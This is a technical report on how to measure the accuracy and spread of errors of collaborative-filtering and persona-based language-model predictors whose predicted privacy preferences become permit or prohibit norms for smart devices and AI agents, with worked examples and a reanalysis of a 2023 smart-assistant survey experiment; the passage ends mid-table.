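# Testing Whether Predicted Human Preferences Are Accurate and Reliable Enough to Build Norms On

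## How a predicted preference becomes a norm

A preference predictor is a model that estimates how much a particular person approves of a particular action. Online shops have long used such models to suggest products, but this report concerns predictors whose estimates determine what a device or an AI system may do on someone's behalf. For example, an estimate might determine whether a smart speaker may send voice recordings to its manufacturer, or whether a software assistant may give a passport number to a travel site. Computer scientists who study systems of many interacting programs call such a rule a norm. A norm in this sense can apply to a single user, so it need not reflect what most people do or think proper.

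Much of the framework comes from two papers by a group at King's College London and the Universitat Politècnica de València. *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2023) argues for the approach informally. *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) adds definitions, an algorithm and a test. Both papers deal with privacy, but the definitions don't limit the method to it.

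### Why predict instead of asking

In their informal paper, Serramia and colleagues argue that asking people what they want often fails to reveal their preferences. Many people never change default settings, even when the defaults go against their wishes, and when software interrupts them with a question, they tend to give whatever answer makes it go away. The paper cites a study in which users ignored cookie banners, the pop-ups that request consent to online tracking, 70% of the time and clicked them for privacy reasons only 10% of the time. It also gives the example of a person who asks a voice assistant about the weather. Before answering, the weather app requests access to the person's contacts so that it can advertise itself to them. The person is tired or in a hurry and says yes, so the device records the opposite of what that person wants. The paper attributes this behavior to privacy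 fatigue, a feeling that one has lost control over one's data and that protecting it is futile.

Later evidence supports part of this. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomised the cookie banners that American participants saw during a week of real browsing. Closing the banner without choosing was the second most common response, after accepting everything, and 52.2% of participants wrongly believed that closing it meant rejecting the cookies. Hiding the "reject" button behind an extra click cut rejections by 17.8% on sites the researchers told participants to visit and by 9.4% in their ordinary browsing, so recorded consent depends partly on the banner's layout.

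Fatigue itself is less certain. Farronato and colleagues showed half their participants a banner at most once every ten minutes and the other half at most once an hour, and found no significant difference in what people chose. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers of a coding assistant refused about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after fifty or more permission prompts. Perhaps it matters how often people are asked, since fifty prompts in one sitting are a heavier load than a banner every ten minutes. AI agents, which carry out errands with a person's data and accounts, are likely to ask often because one errand can require several pieces of data.

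A simpler alternative to prediction is to ask people once. Farronato and colleagues favour a single browser setting, which 62.4% of their participants preferred to a banner on every site. This seems to suit cookies, since only 30.8% of participants varied their choice from site to site when the banner was neutral. It works less well where people's wishes depend on the case. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, put data requests from an imagined assistant to 205 people. About 85% either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment and smart-home tasks, but only 32% to 44% did so in shopping, finance and travel. Prediction has most to offer in those last three areas, because a single setting is too coarse there and asking about each request would mean too many questions.

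A predictor learns from answers people gave when asked. If many of them said yes only because they were tired of being asked, the predictor will reproduce those yeses. Serramia and colleagues expect people to pay attention and answer truthfully if they are asked fewer, better-targeted questions. That is plausible, but they did not test it in either paper.

### Preferences, profiles and norms

An item is one action or question on which people have a preference, such as sharing voice recordings with a manufacturer. It can include conditions, so "share the recordings" and "share the recordings if the user is notified" are separate items. A preference is one person's attitude to one item, expressed as a number from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval), with 0 as neutral. Answers on other scales are easy to convert. For example, on a five-point survey scale, 1 becomes −1, 3 becomes 0 and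 4 becomes 0.5.

A person's preference profile lists their preference for each item. Serramia and colleagues distinguish the real profile, which is complete but which no device can observe, from the device's profile, which has gaps where the person has not given an answer. They define a norm as a rule that either permits an item x, written Per(x), or prohibits it, written Prh(x). They deliberately leave out penalties, rewards and anything else that would require knowledge of a particular field.

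With these terms they split the task into two problems. Preference approximation means filling the gaps so that the completed profile lies as close as possible to the real one. Norm inference means turning the completed profile into norms, such that a device that follows them behaves as the person expects. The split is useful because an error in the numbers does not translate directly into an error in the rules. Suppose the device prohibits anything at or below −0.25, permits anything at or above 0.25, and makes no norm in between. A person whose real preference is −0.9 and whose predicted preference is −0.5 gets the right norm despite an error of 0.4. Someone at 0.3 whom the model places at 0.2 loses a permission through an error of 0.1. Where no norm results, the device has to fall back on something else, such as asking. (How to choose the cut-offs is a matter for a later section.)

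The two papers differ on what strong approval should produce. The informal paper proposes an obligation, so the device must perform the action. The formal paper proposes only a permission, which is safer because a mistaken permission does damage only if a service uses it, whereas a mistaken obligation makes the device act.

Serramia and colleagues give practical reasons for turning predicted preferences into norms instead of having the device consult the predictions directly. Norms are compact. In an earlier survey, Abdi and colleagues gathered more than 800 preferences about smart assistants and condensed them into 17 norms. People can read norms, which helps when a device has to explain its actions. Other services can also plan around them, for instance by delaying a data request until morning if the user prohibits sharing at night.

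### Predicting from people who answered alike

To fill the gaps, Serramia and colleagues use collaborative filtering, the technique behind many shopping recommendations. It predicts a person's answer to an item from the answers given to that item by people who agreed with that person on other items. The method relies on the assumption that two people who agree on the items they have both answered will probably agree on the rest.

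Say the device lacks Ruth's preference on some item. The procedure begins by comparing her with each other user on the items that both have answered. If there are no such items, it assigns no separation to the pair at all. (The informal paper had floated the idea of counting every unknown answer as the maximum distance, which would make two strangers look like opposites.) Where there are items in common, the separation between two users is the sum of the absolute differences between their answers:

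separation(a, b) = sum, over the items both answered, of |a's preference − b's preference|

It is zero when the two agree on everything they have both answered, and it grows with each disagreement.

The procedure next chooses similar users from among the people who have answered the missing item. It takes everyone whose separation from Ruth is at most a set limit, ε. If that yields fewer people than a set minimum, ν, it adds the next nearest until it has ν. The limit keeps the group similar to Ruth, and the minimum keeps a prediction from depending on only one or two people. But when nobody resembles Ruth, the minimum makes the procedure use the nearest people it can find, however far away they are.

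The prediction is then the plain average of the chosen people's preferences on the missing item. It fills in Ruth's missing preference and leaves her own answers unchanged.

Serramia and colleagues work through a small case with three smart-speaker owners, who appear here under invented names. The items are sharing data with the speaker's manufacturer, with the internet provider, and with outside developers who write add-on functions ("skills") for the speaker. The devices hold these answers:

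| | Manufacturer | Internet provider | Outside developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | −1 | −1 | unknown |
| Tom | −1 | unknown | −1 |
| Nadia | 1 | unknown | 1 |

Ruth's preference on outside developers is missing. The only item she shares with either Tom or Nadia is the manufacturer. Ruth and Tom both answered −1 on it, so their separation is 0, while Nadia answered 1, so her separation from Ruth is 2. With ε at 0.5 and ν at 1, only Tom counts as similar, and the prediction for Ruth is his answer on outside developers, −1. This is a clear rejection, so the device prohibits sharing with them. In the example, the prediction matches Ruth's real preference. If a skill had asked her while she was keen to use it, and she had said yes without thinking, the device would have recorded 1, the furthest possible answer from her real preference.

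The outcome depends on the settings, though. If ν is raised to 2, the procedure must also include Nadia. The average of −1 and 1 is 0, so no norm results.

In this example, Ruth and Tom count as perfectly alike based on a single shared answer. The separation is also a sum, so it can be large for people who mostly agree but share many items. Two users who differ by half a point on each of ten items have a separation of 5, while two who share one item and disagree on it completely have a separation of only 2. Dividing by the number of shared items would remove this bias. In their own test, Serramia and colleagues kept the sum and left out anyone with fewer than five questions in common with the person to predict. This avoids relying on one or two shared answers, but it doesn't remove the bias.

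### Predicting from a description of the person

The other main kind of predictor uses a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In persona-based prediction, the model receives a description of a person, called a persona, and must answer a question as that person would. This method doesn't need a table of other users' answers.

Studies differ in what they include in the description. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) used demographics, experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy, but left out all answers to the data-sharing questions. One of its personas is a person aged 18 to 29 who sometimes runs a chatbot on their own machine and agrees that it bothers them when online companies request personal information. The model has to predict how often this person shares names, phone numbers and similar details with a chatbot. The person's real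 answer was "I often share", which shows that people's attitudes can differ from what they do. Without a persona, the models usually defaulted to an average user.

In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) build a persona from a person's earlier answers. A language model reads the answers and writes several short personas. Another model uses each persona to predict those same answers, and the system keeps the one that predicts best. The system then uses feedback on the wrong predictions to write a revised batch, and repeats this for a few rounds at most. To predict a new answer, it gives a model the finished persona, the question and the permitted answers. One advantage is that the user can read and correct the persona, which is hard with a log of a hundred past choices.

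They tried this on the same survey of 1,737 people that Serramia and colleagues used. Portraits that drew on past sharing choices predicted up to 87% of a person's other choices once the researchers had dropped neutral answers, compared with 67% for portraits that drew only on general attitudes. The gap suggests that accuracy depends heavily on what a persona contains, and that knowing only that a predictor is "persona-based" gives little idea of how much information it has.

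A collaborative filter uses other people's answers to the item in question. It doesn't use the item's meaning, so it can't make predictions about a type of data that nobody has yet answered about, or for a newcomer who has answered nothing. A language model can use the wording of a new question and a bare description of a new person, but it lacks other people's answers to the item unless someone supplies them. Those answers can improve predictions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared a language model, given only personas, with a simple statistical model that had the same personal records and also learned from other participants' answers to each item. In two datasets, the statistical model explained 9.00% and 15.35% of the variation in how individuals depart from the average answer, while the language model explained 4.44% and 5.28%.

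A designer can combine a language model with a collaborative filter. Wu and colleagues gave a language model a description of the user, the user's past decisions, and the collaborative filter's high-confidence suggestions. The combination did slightly better than either part alone. Accuracy fell when they also included the filter's uncertain suggestions.

### Two ways to be wrong

A wrong norm can allow what the person rejects or block what the person wants. Wu and colleagues call these errors false grants and false denials. Overall, their combined predictor granted 15.2% of the requests that users would have refused and denied 14.8% of those they would have allowed.

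False grants and false denials can do different amounts of harm even when they are equally common. After a false grant, the data has gone to someone who should not have it, and the person may never find out. People are more likely to notice a false denial, because the booking fails or the fitness app gives no advice, and they can then overrule the norm. But having to do so defeats the purpose of a system that was supposed to spare them the trouble. Which mistake is worse depends on the item and the person. Fawaz and colleagues mention the question of whether a smart assistant may pass someone's sleeping hours to a health and fitness service. Some people gladly share them in return for an analysis of their health, while others find them too private to share regardless of the benefit. Permitting this for everyone would expose the sleeping hours of people who want them kept private, and prohibiting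 it would deny the rest a service they had asked for.

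## Measuring average error and the spread of errors

Whether a predicted preference leads to the right norm, a false grant or a false denial depends largely on how far it lies from the real one. Serramia and colleagues describe these distances with two figures. The average prediction distance (APD), which statisticians usually call the mean absolute error, is the size of the average miss. The prediction standard deviation (PSD) shows how much the misses differ in size. For n predictions that a tester can check against real answers:

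distance = |predicted preference − real preference|

APD = sum of the distances / n

PSD = √( sum of (distance − APD)² / n )

Suppose a device predicts five of Ruth's preferences on the scale from −1 to 1, and she then gives her real answers. The signed error is the predicted value minus the real one.

| Item | Real | Predicted | Signed error | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking data with visitors | −1 | −0.8 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
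| Shopping list with partner | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Call history with manufacturer | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| Calendar with partner | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Voice recordings with outside developers | −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.8 | 0.8 |

The distances add up to 1.5, so the APD is 1.5 / 5 = 0.3. To get the PSD, subtract 0.3 from each distance, square the results and add them up, which gives 0.34. Dividing by 5 gives 0.068, and the square root of that is about 0.26. (Some software divides by n − 1, which would give 0.29 here but makes no visible difference over thousands of predictions.)

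Three of the five predictions are within 0.2 of Ruth's answer, while the last one is off by 0.8. With cut-offs at −0.25 and 0.25, the device handles the first four items correctly but shares recordings with outside developers against Ruth's wishes. If every prediction were off by 0.3, the APD would still be 0.3, but the PSD would be zero.

The 2023 paper's tables report PSD as the standard deviation of the distances, but its text describes PSD as the standard deviation of "these predictions". Taken literally, that means the spread of the predicted values themselves, which for Ruth would be 0.51, about twice the PSD. Only the tables' definition is useful, because under the literal one a perfect predictor would have a high PSD whenever people like some items and dislike others, while a predictor that answered 0 to everything would have a PSD of zero.

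### Other kinds of spread

PSD describes a predictor's errors over many predictions, and calculating it requires the real answers. It is easy to confuse with two other quantities, neighbour spread and between-person spread. Neighbour spread is the standard deviation of the similar people's answers that a collaborative filter uses to make one prediction. A device can calculate it before it knows the user's real answer, so Serramia and colleagues use it in a confidence score for single predictions. Between-person spread is the standard deviation of everyone's real answers to one item, so it measures how much people disagree and doesn't depend on any predictor.

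The three spreads can differ completely. If half of all users answer −1 to an item and the other half answer 1, the between-person spread is 1, the highest possible value on this scale. A predictor that gives everyone a 0 is off by exactly 1 for each person, so its APD is 1 and its PSD is 0. If a collaborative filter finds five neighbours for Ruth who all answered −1, the neighbour spread is 0, but the prediction is off by 2 if Ruth's own answer is 1.

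### Rare large errors

Another common measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE):

RMSE = √( sum of distance² / n )

It follows from the APD and the PSD. Expanding the square in the formula for the PSD gives

(distance − APD)² = distance² − 2 × APD × distance + APD²

Now take the average of each term over all predictions. The left side becomes PSD². On the right, the average of distance² is RMSE², and the average distance is the APD, so the middle term becomes −2 × APD². This leaves PSD² = RMSE² − APD², or

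RMSE² = APD² + PSD²

For Ruth, 0.09 + 0.068 = 0.158, so the RMSE is about 0.40. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017), a conference abstract about ocean forecasts, gives this identity and attributes the RMSE's sensitivity to outliers to the PSD² term. It also suggests plotting the average error on one axis and the spread on the other. The RMSE is then the point's distance from the origin, by Pythagoras's theorem.

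Squaring gives large errors more weight. Ruth's one error of 0.8 makes up 53% of the sum of her distances but 81% of the sum of their squares. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, objected that this makes the RMSE mix the size of the average error with how much the errors vary. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *RMSE or MAE*, recount Willmott and Matsuura's demonstration with sets of four errors. The mean absolute error stays at 2, while the RMSE ranges from 2, when all four errors are 2, to 4, when three predictions are perfect and the fourth is off by 8.

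Ranking models by mean absolute error can give the opposite order from ranking them by RMSE. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, constructed one model that is off by 2 in all 100 cases and another that is off by 0.5 in 95 cases and by 30 in the other five. The second model has a slightly lower mean absolute error (1.975 against 2) but a much higher RMSE (6.7 against 2).

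Hodson (2022) argues in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* that neither measure is better in general. RMSE suits errors that follow a normal distribution, and MAE suits errors that follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails. Errors in predicted preferences can't exceed the length of the scale, so neither distribution fits exactly. For norms, it seems more useful to ask how much harm a large error does. With cut-offs at −0.25 and 0.25, a device can permit something that the user's real preference would prohibit only if the prediction is off by at least 0.5. A predictor with an APD of 0.3 never makes that mistake if its PSD is 0, but may make it often if its PSD is 0.4.

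Readers can therefore calculate the RMSE from the APD and the PSD. They can't work out the APD and PSD from the RMSE alone, since an RMSE of 0.5 could come from an APD of 0.5 with a PSD of 0 or from an APD of 0.3 with a PSD of 0.4.

### The direction of errors

None of these measures shows whether a predictor tends to overestimate or underestimate preferences. Suppose one predictor overestimates every preference by 0.3, and another overestimates half of them and underestimates the rest by the same amount. Both have an APD and RMSE of 0.3 and a PSD of 0. But the predictor that always overestimates makes the device too permissive, so its mistakes tend to be false grants. The designer can fix it by subtracting 0.3 from every prediction, while no single correction would help the other predictor.

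The mean and standard deviation of the signed errors separate these cases. The predictor that always overestimates has a mean signed error of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0, and the mixed one has a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The two figures combine in the same way as the APD and the PSD:

RMSE² = (mean signed error)² + (standard deviation of signed errors)²

Ruth's five signed errors have a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so the device slightly overestimates her approval on average, mostly because of the voice recordings. Five predictions are far too few to establish a tendency. Even with thousands, the mean can be near zero when a predictor is too permissive about banking data and too strict about shopping lists, so it helps to calculate the mean for each item as well. Serramia and colleagues report only absolute distances, so readers can't tell whether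 their predictor tends to be too permissive or too strict.

### Converting between scales

Converting five-point answers to the scale from −1 to 1 halves every distance, because the range shrinks from 4 to 2. The APD, PSD, RMSE and both signed figures therefore halve too, but correlations stay the same.

The 2023 paper's test uses survey answers from 1 to 5, but its tables have no scale label. The distances in them must be on the five-point scale, because random predictions have an average distance of about 1.6. Random guesses among five answers miss by between 1.2 and 2 points on average, depending on the real answer, while on the converted scale the average miss would be at most 1. A reader therefore has to halve the paper's distances before comparing them with cut-offs such as 0.25.

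Other researchers measure error in different units. Ahn and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100, where one step on a five-point scale is 25 points. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, divide the distance between the predicted and actual answers by the length of the scale, subtract the result from 1 and call this accuracy. Predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. They had language models imitate 500 participants in a long-running German household survey, and their best accuracy was 78.8%, so the average error was 21.2% of the scale, or about 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1.

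A predictor can also get the direction of a scale wrong. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two language models answer 42 survey questions as respondents from 30 European countries. Most prompts gave the scale only as numbers, such as "0-10". On some questions the models' average answers ranked the countries backwards, and this stopped when the prompt named both ends of the scale in words. Large errors on an item can therefore come from a reversed scale, which is worth checking before concluding that the model can't predict people's preferences.

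### What other measures miss

The share of exact matches is the easiest score to understand, and it works for answers that have no natural order. But on an ordered scale, it counts a miss by one step the same as a miss by four. It also works poorly for collaborative filters, because they predict averages such as 0.3 that nobody can give as an answer. And if nearly everyone gives the same answer, a predictor can score well without finding the exceptions. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example in which only 100 of 10,000 cases are positive. A rule that always predicts "negative" is right 99% of the time, while a model that finds 80 of the 100 positive cases is right 94.9% of the time.

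Some researchers instead compare the overall distribution of predicted answers with the real one, which can give a much more favourable picture. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested language models on a panel of Dutch households. With no information about the respondents, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of their answers exactly. With their background, a summary of their past answers and the most relevant of those answers, it matched 53.1%. The gap between the predicted and real distributions for each question, on a measure where 0 means identical, fell from 0.530 to 0.306. An accurate distribution is enough for estimating public opinion, but norms for individuals also require each prediction to match the right person. The distribution can't show whether they do because, as Ahn and colleagues point out, shuffling the predictions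 for an item among the participants leaves it unchanged.

Correlation measures whether high predictions go with high answers. When a tester calculates it across all answers at once, it largely reflects differences between items. Suppose three people answer −1, −0.5 and 0 about sharing banking data, and 0, 0.5 and 1 about sharing a shopping list. A predictor that gives everyone −0.5 for banking data and 0.5 for the shopping list has a correlation of 0.77 across the six answers, although it doesn't distinguish between the three people.

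Calculating the correlation separately for each item, across the people who answered it, removes this problem. Ahn and colleagues give an example of how much the choice of score can matter. Toubia and colleagues built language-model imitations of about 2,000 people and judged them successful based on an accuracy score, which measures how close the predicted answers were to the real ones. Peng and colleagues used the same imitations to predict the same people's answers in new studies, but calculated a correlation for each item. These correlations averaged only about 0.2, and Peng and colleagues concluded that the imitations distinguished people poorly.

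Ahn and colleagues summarize a whole test with one figure, the share of variation explained. They subtract each item's average real answer from both the real and the predicted answers, then square the correlation between the results. They use this score to compare a language model with a simpler statistical model. The score depends somewhat on which averages they subtract. In one dataset, the language model's score rises from 4.44% to 5.70% if they subtract each item's average prediction, rather than its average real answer, from the predictions.

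But correlation within an item doesn't register whether the predictions are at the right level. Here are two predictors for the same item:

| | Real | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Person 2 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Person 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Person 4 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Person 5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **APD** | | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| **Correlation** | | 0 | 1 |
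| **Mean signed error** | | 0 | +0.5 |

A has the better APD because its predictions stay near the average answer and are never far off, but they have no relation to who approves more than whom. B has the better correlation because it puts everyone in the right order, though it overestimates each person's answer by 0.5. If a device used the predictions as they are, A would lead to the right result for four of the five people and B for only one. But subtracting 0.5 would make B's predictions perfect, while no such correction would fix A's. The mean signed error shows B's constant error, although in practice the designer would have to estimate the correction from other people's answers to the item.

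The ranking of real predictors also depends on the measure. In the German survey, Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy of the three models that Kinzinger and Hartmann tested, while Qwen 3 had the highest correlation within questions, at 0.59. Letting the models reason before answering raised the correlation but did not change the accuracy. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) recommends measuring both, because a simulator can rank people correctly while exaggerating their differences, or be close on average while ranking them wrongly.

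Some predictors give a probability for each possible answer instead of a single number. Testers can score these by log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the real answer, averaged over all answers. A probability of 0.3 contributes −1.2 and a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. If the predictor gives zero probability to an answer that someone then chooses, the whole score becomes minus infinity. This could easily happen with a collaborative filter that turned the answers of only five neighbours into probabilities. Hodson adds that a log-likelihood is meaningful only for comparing models, so a designer can't use it to judge whether predictions are good enough to become norms.

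Log-likelihood also doesn't measure how far a prediction was from the real answer. Suppose Ruth answers 5 on a five-point scale. One predictor gave 5 a probability of 0.3 and 4 a probability of 0.7, while another gave 5 a probability of 0.3 and 1 a probability of 0.7. Both get the same log-likelihood, although the second was much further off. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), which predicted the choices of language models in economic games, added the ranked probability score for this reason. At each point on the scale, this score takes the difference between the predicted probability of an answer that low or lower and what happened (1 if the real answer was that low or lower, otherwise 0). It then squares the differences and adds them up. Lower is better, and the first predictor scores 0.49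 while the second scores 1.96.

Calibration error measures how closely predicted probabilities match how often the predictions come true. The tester groups predictions with similar probabilities, compares the average probability in each group with the share that came true, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a device gives a thousand users an 80% chance of approving, about 800 should approve. This matters when a device uses its confidence to decide whether to ask the user. Baygin and colleagues constructed three sets of probabilities that lead to the same decisions, with 76.9% accuracy, but have calibration errors of 0.106, 0.013 and 0.094. The error also depends on the number of groups. The error of 0.013 was calculated with ten groups and rises to 0.019 with twenty. A well-calibrated predictor can still be useless for personal norms. If 70% of people approve of an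 item, giving everyone a 70% chance of approving is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish those who approve from those who don't.

### What to report

The result of any measure depends on what the tester averages over. Another of Baygin and colleagues' constructed examples has 700 predictions about ten participants, a few of whom account for most of the data. Accuracy is 85.7% if every prediction counts equally but 69.1% if every participant does. Treating the predictions as independent gives a 95% interval from 82.9% to 88.1%. Resampling whole participants accounts for the tendency of predictions about the same person to succeed or fail together, and widens the interval to 67.7% to 91.6%.

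A report on a preference predictor should contain at least:

- the answer scale, what its two ends mean, and the scale on which the errors appear
- the APD and the PSD, with a statement that the PSD is the standard deviation of the distances, and a histogram of the distances
- the mean and standard deviation of the signed errors, overall and for each item
- the correlation within items, or the squared version with item averages removed
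- for predictors that give probabilities, the log-likelihood or ranked probability score, and the calibration error with the number of groups
- the number of people, items and predictions, whether people or predictions count equally, and intervals based on resampling people

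## Running the test on answers held back from the predictor

To calculate the APD and the PSD, testers need real answers that the predictor has not used. They usually hide some of the answers people have already given, have the predictor estimate them from the rest, and compare its predictions with the hidden answers. Serramia and colleagues tested their collaborative filter this way on a large survey about smart assistants.

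### The survey

Abdi, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants*, asked people how acceptable it would be for an assistant such as Amazon's Alexa to pass on their data. They chose 15 kinds of data, from weather updates to bank details, and wrote eight scenarios for each. In each of two scenarios, participants rated ten recipients from among the people around the user, including partners, neighbours and visitors. Five other scenarios each covered one organisation, such as the provider of a ride-hailing skill, and participants rated each of these once without any condition and five times with conditions such as "if you are notified". In the last scenario, they rated each of the five organisations with no purpose or condition given. This makes 55 questions for each kind of data and 825 in total, all answered on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to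 5 (completely acceptable).

No participant answered all 825 questions. Each got six randomly chosen kinds of data and four randomly chosen scenarios for each kind, which came to between 144 and 199 questions, or about 170 on average. Each question therefore has answers from only about a fifth of the participants.

Abdi and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About half of them didn't use a smart assistant. Of the 2,017 who finished, the researchers dropped 268 who failed an attention check and 12 whose demographic details they couldn't retrieve. That leaves 1,737, the number Serramia and colleagues give, although Abdi and colleagues report 1,738.

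The survey took 14 minutes on average, or at most about five seconds per answer, so some answers are probably careless. Random clicks can make a good predictor look worse because it can't predict them. Other careless participants tick the same box all the way down a list, which is easy to predict and can make a predictor look better.

### The 2023 experiment

Serramia and colleagues randomly chose 347 of the 1,737 participants as test participants. The other 1,390 formed the pool that the filter searched for similar people. For each test participant, the researchers hid a random 20% of the answers, about 35. They judged similarity using only 40% of each person's answers, about 71, for both the test participants and the pool.

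The filter then averaged the answers of similar people. It drew only on people in the pool who had answered the hidden question and had at least five questions in common with the test participant. With the limit ε at 0 and the minimum ν at 5, it used everyone in this group who agreed with the test participant on all their shared questions. If there were fewer than five such people, it added the next nearest until there were five.

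Serramia and colleagues ran this test in three versions. The regular version used test participants chosen at random. The researchers suspected that people who answer nearly everything the same way are easy to predict, so for the medium version they chose only test participants whose answers had a standard deviation of at least 1. For the hard version, they chose the 100 people whose answers varied most. Good neighbours were also harder to find in this version, because the people most similar to a test participant were often test participants too and so no longer in the pool.

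For comparison, they also scored random predictions and the average preferences from the original survey, which give everyone the same prediction for a question. The table adds the RMSE, calculated from the other two columns.

| Predictor | Version | APD | PSD | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filter | Regular | 0.5954 | 0.6757 | 0.90 |
| | Medium | 0.6538 | 0.7207 | 0.97 |
| | Hard | 0.7480 | 0.8707 | 1.15 |
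| Average preferences | Regular | 1.0437 | 0.7069 | 1.26 |
| | Medium | 1.0611 | 0.7093 | 1.28 |
| | Hard | 1.2895 | 0.7765 | 1.51 |
| Random predictions | Regular | 1.6083 | 1.0864 | 1.94 |
| | Medium | 1.578 | 1.080 | 1.91 |
| | Hard | 1.8768 | 1.1286 | 2.19 |

The distances are in points on the scale from 1 to 5, as shown by the average distance of about 1.6 for random predictions. On the scale from −1 to 1, the filter's regular APD is about 0.30 and its PSD about 0.34.

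In the hard version, the random predictions missed by 1.8768 points on average. Random guesses miss by the most when the real answer is 1 or 5, and an average that high is possible only if at least about 80% of the hidden answers were a 1 or a 5. So the people in this version mostly switched between complete acceptance and complete rejection, and a prediction at the wrong end can miss by up to 4 points.

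In the regular version, the filter's average error is 43% lower than the error from using average preferences as predictions. According to Serramia and colleagues, most predictions were within 0.25 of the real answer and few were off by more than 1. With cut-offs at −0.25 and 0.25, a prediction must be off by at least 1 point on this scale to turn a prohibition into a permission. The filter also identified people who disagreed with the majority. The average rating for giving the assistant's provider video call data, with the option of deleting it, was only 2.44, but the filter correctly predicted approval in many cases.

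In the hard version, the filter still has a much lower average error than the average preferences (0.7480 against 1.2895), but its errors are more spread out (0.8707 against 0.7765). The same is true by a small margin in the medium version. For a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose ten people all answer 5. A filter that predicts 5 for eight of them and 1 for the other two is exactly right eight times and off by 4 twice, which gives an APD of 0.8 and a PSD of 1.6. Predicting 3 for everyone is always off by 2, which gives an APD of 2 and a PSD of 0.

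The filter still does better than the average preferences on RMSE, which takes both into account, in all three versions, though by less than on APD. In the hard version, its RMSE is 24% lower and its APD is 42% lower. Average preferences are also a fairly weak baseline, because they ignore everything about the individual. The next section compares the filter with fairer baselines.

### Choosing what to hide

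The measured error depends on which answers the tester hides as well as on the predictor. A tester can hide individual answers, all answers from certain people, all answers about certain items, or everything after a certain date. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) reviews 517 papers about systems that recommend things such as products and films, and concludes that a score describes the model together with the way the tester split the data.

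The most common way to run the test is to hold back randomly chosen answers. Mancino and colleagues counted each dataset in each paper separately and found that 35.8% of these cases tested on a random share of the answers, while another 21.2% tested on one random answer per person. Holding back random answers imitates a device that already has data on most of its user's preferences and is missing a few.

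Holding back individual answers makes prediction easier in the smart-assistant survey, because participants answered related questions together. If the hidden answer is about sharing a home address with a ride-hailing skill "if you are notified", the filter may still have the same person's answer about sharing it without any condition. With 40% of the answers available, there is about a 92% chance that the filter has at least one of the person's other five answers about the same scenario. The experiment therefore shows mainly that the filter can complete a partly answered scenario. To test whether it can predict a user's answers about a scenario they have never seen, a tester would have to hide all of that user's answers about the scenario, or about the whole kind of data.

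Serramia and colleagues also kept the test participants out of the pool, so the experiment shows that the filter works for people whose answers did not help to build it. But each participant supplied about 71 answers, far more than most new users would give. A tester could repeat the experiment with 40, 20, 10 and 5 answers per person to see how quickly the error grows. The usual data splits don't test predictions for new users, so *HORIZON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting user behaviour, includes people missing from the training data.

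To hold out items, the tester hides everyone's answers to a question. This test doesn't work for collaborative filters, but it is the right one for a language model that has to handle new functions or new kinds of data. It is best to hide all the questions about one kind of data at once, since otherwise the predictor can rely on answers to nearly identical questions. This survey would allow 15 such tests, each hiding a different kind of data.

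Many researchers remove test cases with people or items that were missing from the training data. The score then applies only to people and items in the training data, so Mancino and colleagues accept the removal only if the report mentions it.

Norms apply to future decisions, so the most realistic test uses answers given up to a certain date to predict answers given after it. The cutoff date has to be the same for everyone. Suppose a scandal in March turns many people against sharing voice recordings. If a tester hides Ruth's latest answer, from February, but leaves Tom's April answer in the data, the filter can use information that did not exist when Ruth answered. Mancino and colleagues found splits by time, with or without a common date, in about 27% of cases.

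*Time to Split* (2025) compared ways of splitting the data for systems that predict a user's next action, and found that the ranking of models can change with the split. It recommends splitting all users' data at the same date instead of using the popular method of hiding each user's last action. The smart-assistant survey doesn't allow a split by date because each participant answered everything in one sitting. Its results therefore show how well people's answers predict other answers from the same 15 minutes, but provide no evidence about whether a norm would still suit the person a year later.

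However the answers are split, a tester who wants to try several settings, such as different numbers of neighbours, needs a third set of answers for choosing among them. Picking the setting that does best on the test answers makes the final error look too low. For the same reason, any averages a predictor uses should exclude the hidden answers. The average preferences in the 2023 comparison include the test participants' own answers, but with about 350 answers per question, one person's answer hardly changes the average.

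### Why summed separation picks the wrong neighbours

The separation between two people is summed over the questions they share, so people who share few questions tend to look more similar than they are. Requiring at least five shared questions reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

Suppose the filter has three candidates for Ruth's neighbours:

| | Shared questions | Differences | Sum | Average | Adjusted average |
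|---|---|---|---|---|---|
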